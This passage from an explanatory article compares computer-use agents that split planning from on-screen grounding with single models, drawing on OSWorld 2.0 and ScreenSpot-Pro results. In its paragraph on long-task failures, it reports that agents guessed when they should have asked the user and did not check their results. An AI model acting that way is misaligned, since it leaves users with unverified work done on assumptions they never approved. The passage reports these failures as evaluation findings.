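Batching also distorts comparisons at a fixed step limit. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 46.7% to 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps, but by only 49.5% to 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 batched its actions in these runs and Opus didn't, so GPT-5.5 could take many more actions in the same number of steps. GTA1, whose planner may propose only one action per reply, would be at the same disadvantage as Opus. A planner could write several element descriptions in one reply, but each would still need its own grounding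 call.

Delay between looking and clicking can also cause a miss. One OSWorld 2.0 task has a pop-up that keeps moving around a hotel booking page. The agent decides to click the close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A second model call makes that delay slightly longer, but a framework could take a fresh screenshot after the planner finishes and send it to a fast grounding model. GTA1 and SeeAct-V don't do this, since their planner and grounding model work from the same screenshot.

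### What the split still offers

The split's main practical advantage is that developers can replace one part without retraining the other. Agent S3's documentation on the Python Package Index (PyPI) recommends GPT-5 with UI-TARS-1.5-7B for grounding. Users name both models in the command that starts the agent, so they can try a different pair by changing a few words. This is convenient when a better planner comes out every few months, or when a company's own software has icons that a general model doesn't recognise.

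The split also lets developers use planners that can't click. This mattered a great deal for GPT-4o and o3. It matters less now that the best general models hit around 90% of the tiny targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, but a developer may still want to use a cheap or private model that plans well despite being bad at pointing.

Errors are easier to trace in a split agent, because the planner's description of the element records what it meant to click. A single model may name its target in its reasoning before it clicks, but it doesn't have to, and what it writes may not match where it clicks.

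The case against the split is mostly about that same description. The planner has the whole screen and its reasons for choosing a particular button, but has to compress all of this into a sentence. A single model doesn't have to put its target into words, and it still has all that context when it clicks. But the context can also distract it, as Choi's team found with old screenshots.

A planner and an executor trained separately may also work poorly together. Training them jointly, as Co-EPG does, reduces this problem but makes it somewhat harder to replace one without the other.

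Dividing a long task among several agents may stay useful for longer than separating planning from clicking. StateAct's main agent hands subgoals to new subagents so that its own history stays short over hundreds of steps. Anthropic similarly describes Fable 5.2 as a lead agent that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, mainly for engineering work. These subagents are closer to actors than to grounding models, since each one makes its own decisions. They help keep track of a long task, a problem that more accurate clicking doesn't solve.

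### Two abilities in one model

A single model that plans and clicks can still fail at either job. If it clicks "Power Saver" instead of the Dim Screen switch, it may have chosen the wrong action (planning) or failed to locate the right control on the screen (grounding), just as a split agent might. The two mistakes need different training to fix.

Developers still measure the two abilities separately, and a large lead in pointing doesn't guarantee a large lead on whole tasks. Claude Fable 5 misses just over half as many ScreenSpot-Pro targets as GPT-5.6 Sol, but on OSWorld 2.0, Yutori lists Fable only slightly ahead, with 66.1% partial credit to Sol's 62.7%. Two models can't establish a pattern, and a model that tends to use code has less need to point.

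*Evolving in Tasks* (2025) presents a way to combine planning and grounding skills from separate sources in one seven-billion-parameter model without further training.

Adding a separate grounding model, as in the comparisons with o3 and Opus 4.5, can help show whether planning or clicking limits a single model.

On long tasks, the evidence suggests that failures come mainly from planning. *OSWorld 2.0* reviewed failed runs and found that agents could usually click and write code, but lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their results. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Agents did worst on tasks where they had to work out or remember information that the instructions didn't state.

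Some failures still come from problems with perception and timing. Of the tasks a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. An agent that works from occasional screenshots, whether it uses one model or two, can't reliably close a moving pop-up or watch an edited video to check that it looks right, though people do both easily.
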